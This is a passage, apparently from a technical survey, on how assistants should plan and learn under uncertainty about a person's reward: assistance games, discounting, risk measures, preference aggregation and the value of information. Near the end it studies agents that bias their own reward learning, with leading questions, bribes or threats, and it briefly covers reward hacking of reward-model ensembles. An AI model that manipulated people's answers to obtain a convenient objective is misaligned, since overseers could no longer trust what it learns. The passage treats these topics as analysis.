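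Fern and colleagues describe the problems in this proof as pathological, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They also study an easier class of problems, in which the person is competent alone, accepts help whenever it is useful, and loses nothing when help is not useful. In these problems, a simple myopic rule does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. Its expected shortfall is at most the entropy of the distribution over goals, which grows only logarithmically with the number of goals when all are equally likely.

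Planning also becomes easier if the agent can't influence what it learns. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that learns nothing about its reward until a person reveals it completely. They compare this to an empty restaurant that must prepare for a range of orders before the first customer arrives. The value of a plan then has two parts: the mean reward the agent collects before the true reward is revealed, and how well it can pursue the true reward afterward.

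If the announcement has the same probability p at every step, Turner and colleagues show that the agent can find its best policy for the waiting period by solving an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) r̄(s) + p E[V*(s, r)].

The second term rewards the agent for staying in states where it could do well under many candidate rewards. With p = 0.1, if a fully informed agent could expect to earn 10 more from one state than from another, the first state's bonus is 1 higher per step. The agent can therefore solve an ordinary MDP, which can be done efficiently, instead of planning over beliefs. This method does not cover the two-doors problem, because there the assistant learns the true reward only if it gives up some reward to enter the hall.

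### What to do while waiting for an answer

People don't always answer at once. The person may be busy, or may need time to understand the question. Cohn and colleagues study a robot that asks its operator a question and then has to decide how to act until the reply arrives. They assume it asks no further questions afterward. The value of a question q combined with an interim policy π is the sum of three terms:

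- minus the cost of asking q;
- the expected mean reward, under the present belief, that the robot collects while it waits;
- the discounted expected value of the state the robot is in when the answer arrives, given what the answer has taught it.

The third term means the robot can't choose what to ask separately from what to do while it waits for the answer. Asking whether the user wants coffee is useless if the robot pours the tea before the answer arrives. While it waits, the robot could boil the water, which it needs for either drink.

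Cohn and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which an agent assembles a machine from three components, each available in three types. The agent doesn't know which types its user prefers, and can't change a component's type once it has chosen it. It loses 0.2 in reward for every step before the machine is finished. At the start, the agent may ask which type is best for one component. There is no penalty for asking, and the answer arrives two steps later.

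Over 180 trials, the agent that chose its question and its interim policy together did best. It asked about a component it was unsure of and meanwhile set the ones it was more confident about. An agent that kept to its original plan while it waited did less well, because it sometimes reached a component before the answer about that component arrived. An agent that always stopped and waited did worse than one that asked nothing, and had the worst results overall. Even a free question can therefore lower an agent's total reward if the agent responds badly to the delay. The size of the effect depends on the penalty for each step, and a larger difference between good and bad types would make waiting more attractive.

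To save computation, Cohn and colleagues group the beliefs that different answers could produce if their mean rewards are similar. With 20 groups in place of 382 beliefs, the agent performed almost as well and needed about 30% of the computing time. Grouping by mean reward is reasonable because an agent that will learn nothing more needs only the mean reward. However, their theorem to justify the grouping is wrong as printed, because it bounds the difference in the expected optimal value of a fully informed agent. In the drinks example, such an agent expects 10, but it would expect only 6 if the rewards were known to be 5, 5 and 6, even though the mean rewards are identical. The theorem does hold for the value their algorithm uses, which is the value of the best policy for the mean reward.

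### Learning and acting together

In RLHF, the agent learns the reward first and then acts on it. In an assistance game, the setting of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the human and the assistant share a reward that only the human knows. The assistant can learn from the human's actions at any time, and can act before it has finished learning.

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), Shah and colleagues showed that if the person follows a fixed policy, finding the assistant's best policy amounts to solving a POMDP. The assistant therefore needs no separate instruction to learn, because it will ask or observe whenever doing so improves its expected reward. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites the same work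 for a related advantage, that an assistant can reduce its uncertainty where it matters for its decisions.

Suppose the cupboard holds all three drinks half the time and only juice otherwise. The person always answers correctly, but each question reduces the reward by 1. An assistant that has to learn the reward before it acts asks first and then opens the cupboard, for an expected value of ½ · 10 + ½ · 6 − 1 = 7. An assistant that can act before learning the reward opens the cupboard first and asks only if it finds all three drinks, for an expected value of ½ · 9 + ½ · 6 = 7.5.

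The equivalence with a POMDP depends on the person's policy staying fixed, but people may change their behaviour because they know the assistant is learning from it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the assistant's update depends on the person's whole policy, not just the action it observes. Someone who walks to the kettle reveals a taste for tea only if they would have gone elsewhere when they wanted something different. When the person adapts too, the problem becomes a game in which both sides have to find good policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two interact repeatedly, measuring success against the best pair of policies in hindsight.

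Laidlaw and colleagues tested the fixed-policy approach on a much larger problem than earlier researchers had attempted. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant earns 1 for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one. With a standard reinforcement learning method, it learned to build almost nothing, apparently because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and used these predictions to search through possible futures.

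A simulated builder working alone took 245 actions to complete about 90% of a house. The builder took 241 with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and 179 with the new assistant. Human players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. Players were impressed that the new assistant learned from corrections. After they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

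These results show that an assistant can act usefully under enormous uncertainty about the goal, even though exact planning is impossible. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant that first learned a reward function and then planned for it, so the results do not measure how much an assistant gains from learning and acting at the same time.

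## In what other cases does the average reward give the wrong plan?

Even an agent that learns nothing while it acts can choose the wrong plan by planning for an average. The averaging result applies to the reward, but not to the transition probabilities or the discount factor. It also assumes that the agent maximizes expected value, that its candidate rewards share one scale, and that it has their mean rather than some other summary of them. Each of these assumptions can fail even in a simple problem, such as choosing a drink.

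### Uncertain dynamics

Suppose the coffee machine fails with the same probability q at every press, and q is either 0 or 0.9, with equal probability. The assistant needs a second press only if the first fails, a third only if the first two fail, and so on, so the expected number of presses is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). This is 1 if q is 0 and 10 if q is 0.9, an average of 5.5. Using the mean failure probability of 0.45 in the formula instead gives only about 1.8.

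The two calculations first differ at the third press, which the assistant needs if the machine fails twice in a row. The average probability of this is 0.405 (half of 0.81), but using the mean failure probability gives 0.45², or about 0.20. The results differ because a policy's value, though linear in the reward, contains products of transition probabilities, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

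This can change the plan. Suppose each press has a reward of −1, coffee is worth 10, and juice, which is always available, is worth 6.

| Plan | Good machine | Bad machine | Average | Value at q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the juice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Press until it works | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Press once, then take juice if it fails | 9 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

An assistant that plans with the mean probability keeps pressing until the machine works, because with q fixed at 0.45 its prospects look the same after every failure. This plan is worse than taking the juice. The best of the three plans is to press once, because a single failure proves that the machine is the bad one.

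The best plan here depends on what has already happened, as is typical when there are several candidate models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if the models differ only in their rewards, then for any weighting of the models, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal. If the transition probabilities differ too, the agent may need to remember its history. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the best single policy for a weighted set of such models is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They apply their work to treating blood pressure and cholesterol, where published models of cardiovascular risk conflict.

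Planning for the mean probabilities is sometimes good enough. According to Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, it is exact if only the transition probabilities are unknown and the agent can never return to a state. Each product then combines probabilities from different states, which their model treats as independent. If two states shared an unknown probability, as with two machines of the same make used one after the other, the q² problem would return even without a loop. With loops the method is approximate, but it was generally accurate in their tests on small problems. Steimle and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, find that it can be nearly optimal when the models are similar and tends to fall further short of the optimum as the models diverge.

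Even with a single press, the average reward can give the wrong plan if the reward and the dynamics are correlated. People who like coffee are more likely to keep their machine in repair. In an extreme case, either coffee is worth 10 to the person and the machine always works, or coffee is worth 0 and the machine never works. If the two cases are equally likely and there is no penalty for pressing, trying for coffee is worth ½ · 10 = 5. An assistant that averages the reward and the dynamics separately expects a cup half the time and values it at 5, so it calculates ½ · 5 = 2.5. If the alternative is juice worth 4, and there is time for only one of the two, it wrongly chooses the juice. The missing 2.5 is the covariance between getting the coffee and its worth. To avoid the error, the assistant has to calculate the plan's value under each candidate reward, using the transition probabilities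 that go with that reward, and then average those values.

### Uncertain discounting

An agent may know what a person wants but not how much less the person cares about later rewards. Suppose the discount factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. A reward one step away then has an average weight of 0.7. Two steps away, the average weight is (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53, while a constant factor of 0.7 would give 0.49. Ten steps away, the average is 0.17, while the constant factor would give 0.03. No constant factor matches the average weights, because the ratio of each step's weight to the previous step's rises from 0.7 towards 0.9. With a factor of 0.5, the weight on distant rewards soon becomes negligible, so nearly all of the average comes from the factor of 0.9.

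Economists know this result from the debate over long-term projects such as limiting climate change. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argues for averaging discount factors across scenarios, not discount rates. If the annual rate is 1% or 5% with equal probability, a dollar in 100 years is worth about 19 cents today on average, compared with 5 cents at the mean rate of 3%. Weitzman proves that the effective rate at time t is a weighted average of the candidate rates, with weights proportional to each scenario's probability times its discount factor at t. As t grows, the weights shift towards the lowest rate, and the effective rate converges to it. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman applied the idea to a survey of 2,160 economists. Even if each of them believes the rate is constant, the spread of their opinions implies a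 rate that declines significantly over time.

A discount factor can also represent the chance of surviving each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) uses this interpretation for agents that are unsure how dangerous their environment is. If the hazard rate λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging the survival probability exp(−λt) gives the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.1, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.09, compared with 0.00005 for a known hazard rate of 0.1.

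A declining rate can make an agent abandon its own plans. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with two objectives. At each step the agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 discounted by 0.5 per step, or works, for a reward of 0.3 discounted by 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

| Plan | Total |
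|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

An agent that considers the two objectives equally likely ranks the plans the same way, because its expected values are half the totals. It prefers to play today and work from tomorrow. But if it restarts the calculation each day, it gets the same totals every time and always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

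Pitis proves that the problem is general. Apart from trivial cases, no way of combining the objectives meets three conditions for every set of discount factors: the combined preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, be indifferent whenever every objective is indifferent, and rank tomorrow's actions today as they will tomorrow. All three conditions can be met if the discount factors are equal.

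The agent can avoid this problem by remembering how much time has passed. After one step, it should multiply the reward for play by 0.5 and the reward for work by 0.9. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.25 + 0.81 · 3 = 2.68, and working at once is worth 0.9 · 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. Pitis's remedy adds one such parameter per objective to the state. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that with several discount factors, there may be no near-optimal policy that depends only on the state, but there are near-optimal policies that also depend on the time. Once the state includes the time, the agent can use the average reward again, provided that it discounts each candidate's reward before averaging.

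### Other attitudes to risk

In the version of the drinks example where juice is worth only 4 under both rewards, an agent that maximizes expected value brings coffee or tea, each of which has a mean reward of 5.

Minimax regret leads to a different choice. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this rule to agents that know only a set of possible reward functions, and credit it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. A policy's maximum regret is its largest shortfall from the best policy over all candidate rewards:

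MR(π) = max_r [ max_π′ V(π′, r) − V(π, r) ]

The rule is to pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Coffee has a regret of 10 if reward 2 is true, and tea has a regret of 10 if reward 1 is true. Juice has a regret of 6 either way, so it is the best single drink. Tossing a coin between coffee and tea is better still, with an expected value of 5 and a regret of 5 under either reward, and no other mixture improves on this. Minimax regret can therefore give an agent a reason to toss a coin, which maximising expected value never does.

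A more familiar cautious rule, maximin, picks the policy with the best worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier consider it too conservative. Suppose coffee is worth 10 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2, and water is worth 1 under both. Maximin picks the water, because its worst case is 1 and the coffee's is 0. The water's maximum regret is 9 and the coffee's is 1, so minimax regret picks the coffee of the two.

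Minimax regret requires no probabilities, which helps when nobody can justify a particular set of them. It also guarantees that, whichever candidate is true, no other policy would have done better by more than the maximum regret. But it ignores probabilities even when the agent has good ones. If reward 1 had a probability of 0.99, coffee would have an expected value of 9.9, but the rule would still select the coin toss. Minimax regret is also harder to compute than maximin, because the agent cannot work backward one step at a time. Doing so would allow a different worst-case reward function at each step, but the same one applies throughout.

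Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does use the belief. At level α, it is a policy's average value over the worst α of the probability. With α = 1 it is the ordinary expected value, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. For coffee, the worst half of the probability has value 0 and the rest has value 10, so for any α of at least ½

CVaR(coffee) = 10(α − ½)/α.

Juice always has a CVaR of 4, so the agent brings coffee (or tea) if α is above 5/6 and juice if α is below 5/6. The mean reward is not enough to determine this choice, because an agent certain that the drinks are worth 5, 5 and 4 has the same mean reward but should bring coffee at every α.

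The CVaR of the coin toss depends on what kind of risk the agent dislikes. With α = ½, the CVaR is 5 if the agent minds only its uncertainty about the reward, because the toss has an expected value of 5 under both candidates. If the agent minds ending up with a worthless drink for any reason, the CVaR is 0. Researchers often choose the first version. For example, *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) computes a policy's expected performance under each possible set of costs and transition probabilities. It then applies a related measure, value at risk, which is the performance the policy reaches with a chosen probability. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies risk measures in the same way to unknown transition probabilities, which it describes as a harder case than unknown rewards.

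A more practical reason for caution is that developers who train language models or ranking systems do not fully trust their reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that even identically trained reward models give the same response different scores, because data are limited and training is partly random. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), taking the lowest score from several models, or penalising differences between their scores, makes it harder for training to exploit one faulty model that scores bad responses highly.

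*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) tests a penalty of this kind in a system that arranges items into lists. The developers score each list by the average of several reward models minus 0.01 times their standard deviation. They compare this with a single reward model, and point out that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, since any gain could come from the averaging alone. The penalty is also very small. It would lower the score for coffee, which has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, to 4.95. The coefficient would have to exceed 0.2 before juice scored higher.

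Theoretical results suggest that such penalties provide only limited help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of n reward models cancel out on average, training on their mean score approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n. A penalty therefore adds less as the number of models grows. Averaging does not remove a bias that the models share, and disagreement does not reveal it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives formulas for J models whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ. The error variance of their mean score is σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), and their expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J if they have no separate offsets. With five models and a correlation of 0.9, averaging leaves 92% of the error variance, while the disagreement is only 8% of σ². The models would agree closely even though their mean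 score was almost as unreliable as a single model's score.

### No common scale

If juice is back at its original 6 and every number under reward 2 is multiplied by ten, the agent brings tea, which now has a mean reward of 50, although the person's preferences under reward 2 have not changed. If the numbers represent only choices, including choices between lotteries, neither version is more correct, and the answer the averaging result gives depends on the choice of scale.

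Rescaling each reward so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 1 can still give the wrong plan, because an option the agent would never choose can change the result. With only the three drinks, rescaling restores the original answer, juice. Suppose the menu also includes salt water, worth −90 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2. After rescaling, the differences among the original three drinks become very small under reward 1 but stay the same under reward 2. The averages are then 0.50 for coffee, 0.95 for tea and 0.78 for juice, so the agent switches to tea.

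Moral philosophers have argued about this problem at length, with moral theories in place of reward functions. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner choosing between giving to a malaria charity and giving to close relatives. An impartial theory, with probability 0.4, values the two gifts at 1000 and 10. A family-centred theory, with probability 0.6, values them at 40 and 60. The expected values are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. But dividing the impartial theory's numbers by 100, which changes none of that theory's judgments, makes the expected values 28 for the charity and about 36 for the family.

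Sceptics conclude that values under different moral theories can never, or almost never, be compared. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) sets out three of their arguments and then replies to them. The first is that in many cases no comparison seems natural, even between closely related theories. The second is that in other cases the natural comparison lets one theory outweigh the rest. Brian Hedden's example is a policy that raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, an agent should support the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999% sure that only the average matters. The third argument, the one about drinks, is that a theory's ranking of lotteries fixes its numbers only up to an arbitrary unit, so numbers from different theories cannot be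 compared.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the first two arguments show at most that some comparisons fail, while others seem obvious. For example, if two versions of utilitarianism differ only on whether animals count, it is natural to hold that saving a human life has the same value under both. The third argument would rule out even this comparison, so they think it rules out too much. They also reject rescaling rules that use only the pattern of a theory's numbers, such as its best and worst values. Because these rules don't take into account that the two theories value humans equally, they would typically shrink the value of a human life under the theory that also counts animals.

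In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney turns the appeal to shared content into a method for comparing value across theories. In his example, an agent is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does too. If both theories value pleasure equally, a unit of pleasure can be the common unit. The expected value of an option is then the value of its pleasure plus the probability that beauty has value times the value its beauty would have, all measured in that unit. Tarsney concedes that the method fails if the agent thinks the theories disagree about what makes pleasure valuable, and he claims only that some comparisons are possible.

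Makins is less convinced that the theories themselves can supply the scale, even when they agree about the nature of value. Makins proposes that the agent ask how much it would want each option if a given theory were true. The answers share a scale because they all measure one agent's desires, though the result depends on what that agent wants. Jennifer Rose Carr instead spreads the agent's belief over hypotheses narrower than whole theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* replies that the agent still has to justify its comparisons between those hypotheses.

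The sceptics are right that choices under each candidate reward separately cannot fix a common scale, so the scale has to come from an additional assumption. A modest one may be enough for an assistant with one user. If every candidate reward gives a minute of the person's waiting time a value of −1, that minute serves the same purpose as Tarsney's unit of pleasure. The assistant can then measure the value of coffee or tea by how long a wait the person would accept for it. This still assumes that waiting is equally bad for the person whichever reward is true. That assumption is much harder to defend when the candidates belong to different people.

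### Comparisons pooled from different people

Developers of reward models often collect comparisons from many people and fit one reward function to all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the result is generally not the average of those people's rewards. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the identity of the person who answered. If developers fit the Bradley-Terry model to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a person drawn at random prefers it to another option.

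Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose that, compared with leaving the information out, including it is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the other 20%. The mean value of including it is 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favor omitting it, so the fitted reward is higher when the chatbot leaves it out.

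With more than two options, Borda count can also differ from majority rule. Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea and tea to juice, and the other 40% prefer tea to juice and juice to coffee. Coffee wins 60% of comparisons with each other drink, for a Borda count of 0.6. Tea wins 40% of comparisons with coffee and 100% with juice, for a count of 0.7. The fitted reward therefore puts tea first, although most people prefer coffee. If the developers had never asked about juice, the fitted reward would have put coffee first.

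The mean reward could favour either drink:

| | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: first group (60%) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Case A: second group (40%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Case A: mean | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Case B: first group (60%) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Case B: second group (40%) | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Case B: mean | 6 | 9.4 | 3.6 |

If people answer without error, both cases produce the same comparisons, but coffee has the highest mean in case A and tea in case B. No method that uses only these comparisons can be right in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited data.

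The fitted reward does rank options by their mean reward if people's deviations from each option's mean are independent and follow one common distribution (subject to a mild technical condition). This is plausible for random errors of judgment, but not for the Pell Grant, where one option matters enormously to a few people and the other does not. Borda count replaces each person's reward for an option with its rank among all the options, so it gives less weight to strong preferences than the mean does. This harms a minority with a great deal at stake, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues regard as a possible advantage. Because Borda count is a voting rule, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

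As a partial remedy, they train reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response rather than one score. They tested this on a public dataset in which people judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, with no label to show the model which standard was used. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One of the new models did so for 32% when judged by its ordinary scores, but for only 13% when each answer was scored at the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66%. For a second version, the same change in scoring reduced the rate from 30.5% to 20.3% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

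Caution helped here because the spread in the scores reflected a real conflict between two objectives, one of which should have ruled out the harmful answers. The same rule would not help the low-income students, because their strong interest in the grant information would appear at the top of the distribution, and a score taken from the bottom would not reflect it.

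## Can learning about the objective make an agent worse off?

In the drinks example, asking "coffee or tea?" never has negative value, however unreliable the answer, because the assistant can ignore the answer and bring juice. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that the same holds for any decision and any free source of information, if the agent maximises expected value and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. The proof also assumes that asking does not change what the agent is asking about, but asking a person what they want may change what they want.

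### Good's theorem

Let π* be the best policy under the agent's present belief. After any answer y the agent could still follow π*, so the best policy for the updated mean reward r̄_y is at least as good as π*. Averaging over the answers gives

Σ_y P(y) max_π V(π, r̄_y) ≥ Σ_y P(y) V(π*, r̄_y) = V(π*, r̄) = max_π V(π, r̄).

The middle step holds because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward and the updated mean rewards, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to the current mean reward. The EVOI is the left side minus the right side, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if π* is still a best policy after every answer.

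The theorem concerns what the agent can expect in advance, so learning can still turn out badly in a particular case. An assistant that relies on the 80% answer brings a worthless drink one time in five, when juice would have been worth 6, but asking was still the right choice. The theorem also covers only an agent's own learning. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points to a later paper by Good on deciding whether somebody else should learn more before choosing. The argument fails there because the other person may draw conclusions that the first person does not share.

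### Sources that are better for every decision

The EVOI of a question depends on the decision the agent faces, but some sources of information are better than others whatever the decision. Suppose someone listening through a door mishears a third of the person's answers, hearing "tea" for "coffee" or the reverse. If the original answers are right 80% of the time, the overheard ones are right ⅔ · 0.8 + ⅓ · 0.2 = 60% of the time. An agent with the original answers could flip a third of them at random and then act as the listener would, so it can always do at least as well as the listener.

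Statisticians call the overheard answers a garbling of the original ones, because anyone could produce them from the originals by adding noise that doesn't depend on the truth. David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one source is at least as good as another for every decision only if the second is a garbling of the first. So if neither source is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decision.

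For example, we can compare the 80% answer with a polite guest's answer. A guest who prefers coffee always says "coffee". A guest who prefers tea says "tea" half the time, and otherwise says "coffee" to save trouble. The answer "tea" proves that reward 2 is true, while "coffee" raises the probability of reward 1 only to ⅔.

| | EVOI of the 80% answer | EVOI of the polite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Juice worth 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
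| Juice worth 9 | 0 | 0.25 |

When juice is worth 9, the assistant should give up the juice only if it is nearly certain of the person's favourite, and only the polite guest can make it that certain. No single score for questions can rank these two correctly for both decisions.

### Agents that refuse free information

Good's proof compares acting on the answer with ignoring it. If an agent's choice after hearing the answer will differ from the one it would now want itself to make, it does not really have the option of ignoring the answer. Such an agent can have good reason to refuse free information.

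Learning about the objective can make agents worse off if they do not maximise expected value. The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that any agent that violates this axiom will avoid information in some situation.

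One example is an assistant that judges its prospects by conditional value at risk at level ½, which is the average over the worst half of the probability. Juice is worth 6 again. Half the time, the person shrugs, whichever drink they prefer. Otherwise they name a drink, and are right nine times in ten. After a shrug, the assistant brings juice. After a named drink, the worst half of the probability consists of 0.1 with a worthless drink and 0.4 with a drink worth 10, which averages 8, so the assistant brings the named drink.

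Before it asks, the assistant calculates that asking gives a 5% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 6 and a 45% chance of 10. The worst half of this distribution averages 0.45 · 6/0.5 = 5.4, less than the 6 it can get by bringing juice without asking. It therefore chooses not to ask, although asking would raise the expected value from 6 to 7.5. It could plan to ask and then bring juice whatever the answer, but it knows it will not stick to that plan once it hears a drink named.

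Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes, has the same consequence, and Buchak considers this a serious drawback of the theory. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue instead that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable. Schlee, in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, shows that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that meets a modest condition, a weak dominance axiom, so only incomplete information can make such an agent worse off. The assistant above would accept an answer that was always right, since it would then be sure of getting 10.

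Agents without precise probabilities can also refuse free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an urn with 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent considers every mixture possible and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff across those mixtures. A bet that pays 10 if the drawn ball is red or yellow is worth 10 · ⅔ = 6.67. The agent prefers it to a bet that pays 10 if the ball is black or yellow, which is worth 10 · ⅓ = 3.33 because there may be no yellow balls.

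Now suppose the agent can find out for free whether the ball is yellow before it chooses between black and red. Both bets pay if it is yellow. If it is not, the probability of black is between ⅓ and 1, depending on the mixture. Black is then worth at least 3.33 and red may be worth nothing, so the agent switches to black. The agent can foresee this switch before it learns anything, when it values the bet on black at 3.33. It would therefore pay up to 3.33 not to find out.

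Al-Najjar and Weinstein think an agent should be embarrassed by this choice, and count it as evidence against theories that treat aversion to unknown odds as rational. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed that the agent discard whichever probabilities would upset its original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that its beliefs would then change for reasons other than evidence. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that Bayesian decision theory with a single well-behaved prior was the only theory they knew of under which an agent never pays to avoid free data.

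Neth replies that even this theory can require an agent to refuse free data. Brian Skyrms had pointed out that Good's proof assumes both that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and that it is certain it will. Suppose the answer about coffee and tea is right only 55% of the time. An assistant that updates correctly still brings juice, so asking has no value. If the assistant assigns some probability ε to trusting the answer too much and bringing the named drink, it expects to lose 0.5ε by asking, so it should not ask if ε is above zero.

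When the information is useful, the doubt has to be larger. In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second flip of a coin whose bias she does not know. Without further evidence, no bet is worth more than zero. If she watches the first flip, the probability that the second will match it is ⅔. A small bet on a match, which wins or loses 1 dollar, is then worth ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. A large bet, which wins 2 dollars or loses 10, is worth ⅔ · 2 − ⅓ · 10 = −2. But Ann thinks she may overreact to the first flip, with probability ε, and take the large bet. Watching is therefore worth

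(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative if ε is above 1/7. Neth supposes that an overreacting Ann puts the probability of a match at 0.9, but at exactly 0.9 the two bets look equally good to her. The example needs a slightly higher figure. Neth's point is that Ann need never overreact for her refusal to be rational, as long as she has good reason to think she might.

People may decline medical tests for this reason, and teachers may grade without looking at names. Artificial agents also have reason to doubt that they will update correctly on what they learn. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, which questions whether such agents will always defer to people, Neth (2025) notes that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so real systems can at best approximate it.

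Ann, the risk-averse assistant and the agent with the urn would all accept the information if they could fix their response to every possible answer beforehand and be sure of carrying it out. Ignoring the answer would then be a real option, as Good's proof requires. But working out such a plan may be too hard when there are many possible answers.

### Agents that influence what they learn

Suppose tea is in the cupboard, but coffee requires a trip to the shop that reduces the reward by 3. If the assistant asks an honest question and always gets a correct answer, the reward is 7 when the person prefers coffee and 10 when they prefer tea, an average of 8.5. The assistant can also ask "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?", to which the person always politely says yes.

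An assistant with a correct response model learns nothing from the yes to the leading question and would still bring juice, worth 6, so it prefers the honest question. If its designers instead told it to serve whatever preference the person expresses, it expects 10 from the leading question and 8.5 from the honest one. It therefore asks the leading question and brings tea, which is worth 5 under the original belief, less than the juice.

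Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists other ways to get a convenient answer: asking particular people, asking when they are tired, using ambiguous language, or bribing or threatening them. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a test for whether a learning process leaves room for this. Let h stand for a complete history, the record of everything the agent does and observes, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process assigns to reward function R after that history. The process is unbiased if

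Σ_h P(h | π) P(R | h)

is the same for every policy π, for each R. The agent may expect to learn something, but it cannot expect to move the probabilities in a direction of its choice. The honest question leaves the expected probability of reward 2 at ½. The leading question raises it to 1, so the process that takes every answer at face value is biased.

### Choosing what is worse under every reward

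An agent with a biased learning process may choose an action that is certain to be worse than another under every candidate reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its objective. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The banker reward yields 10 and the doctor reward yields 1, but asking the mother reduces either reward by 1. The child still asks the mother, because it then gets 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would yield more under either reward.

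| | Banker's reward | Doctor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns. But the child will judge the outcome by the reward it ends up with, so it compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

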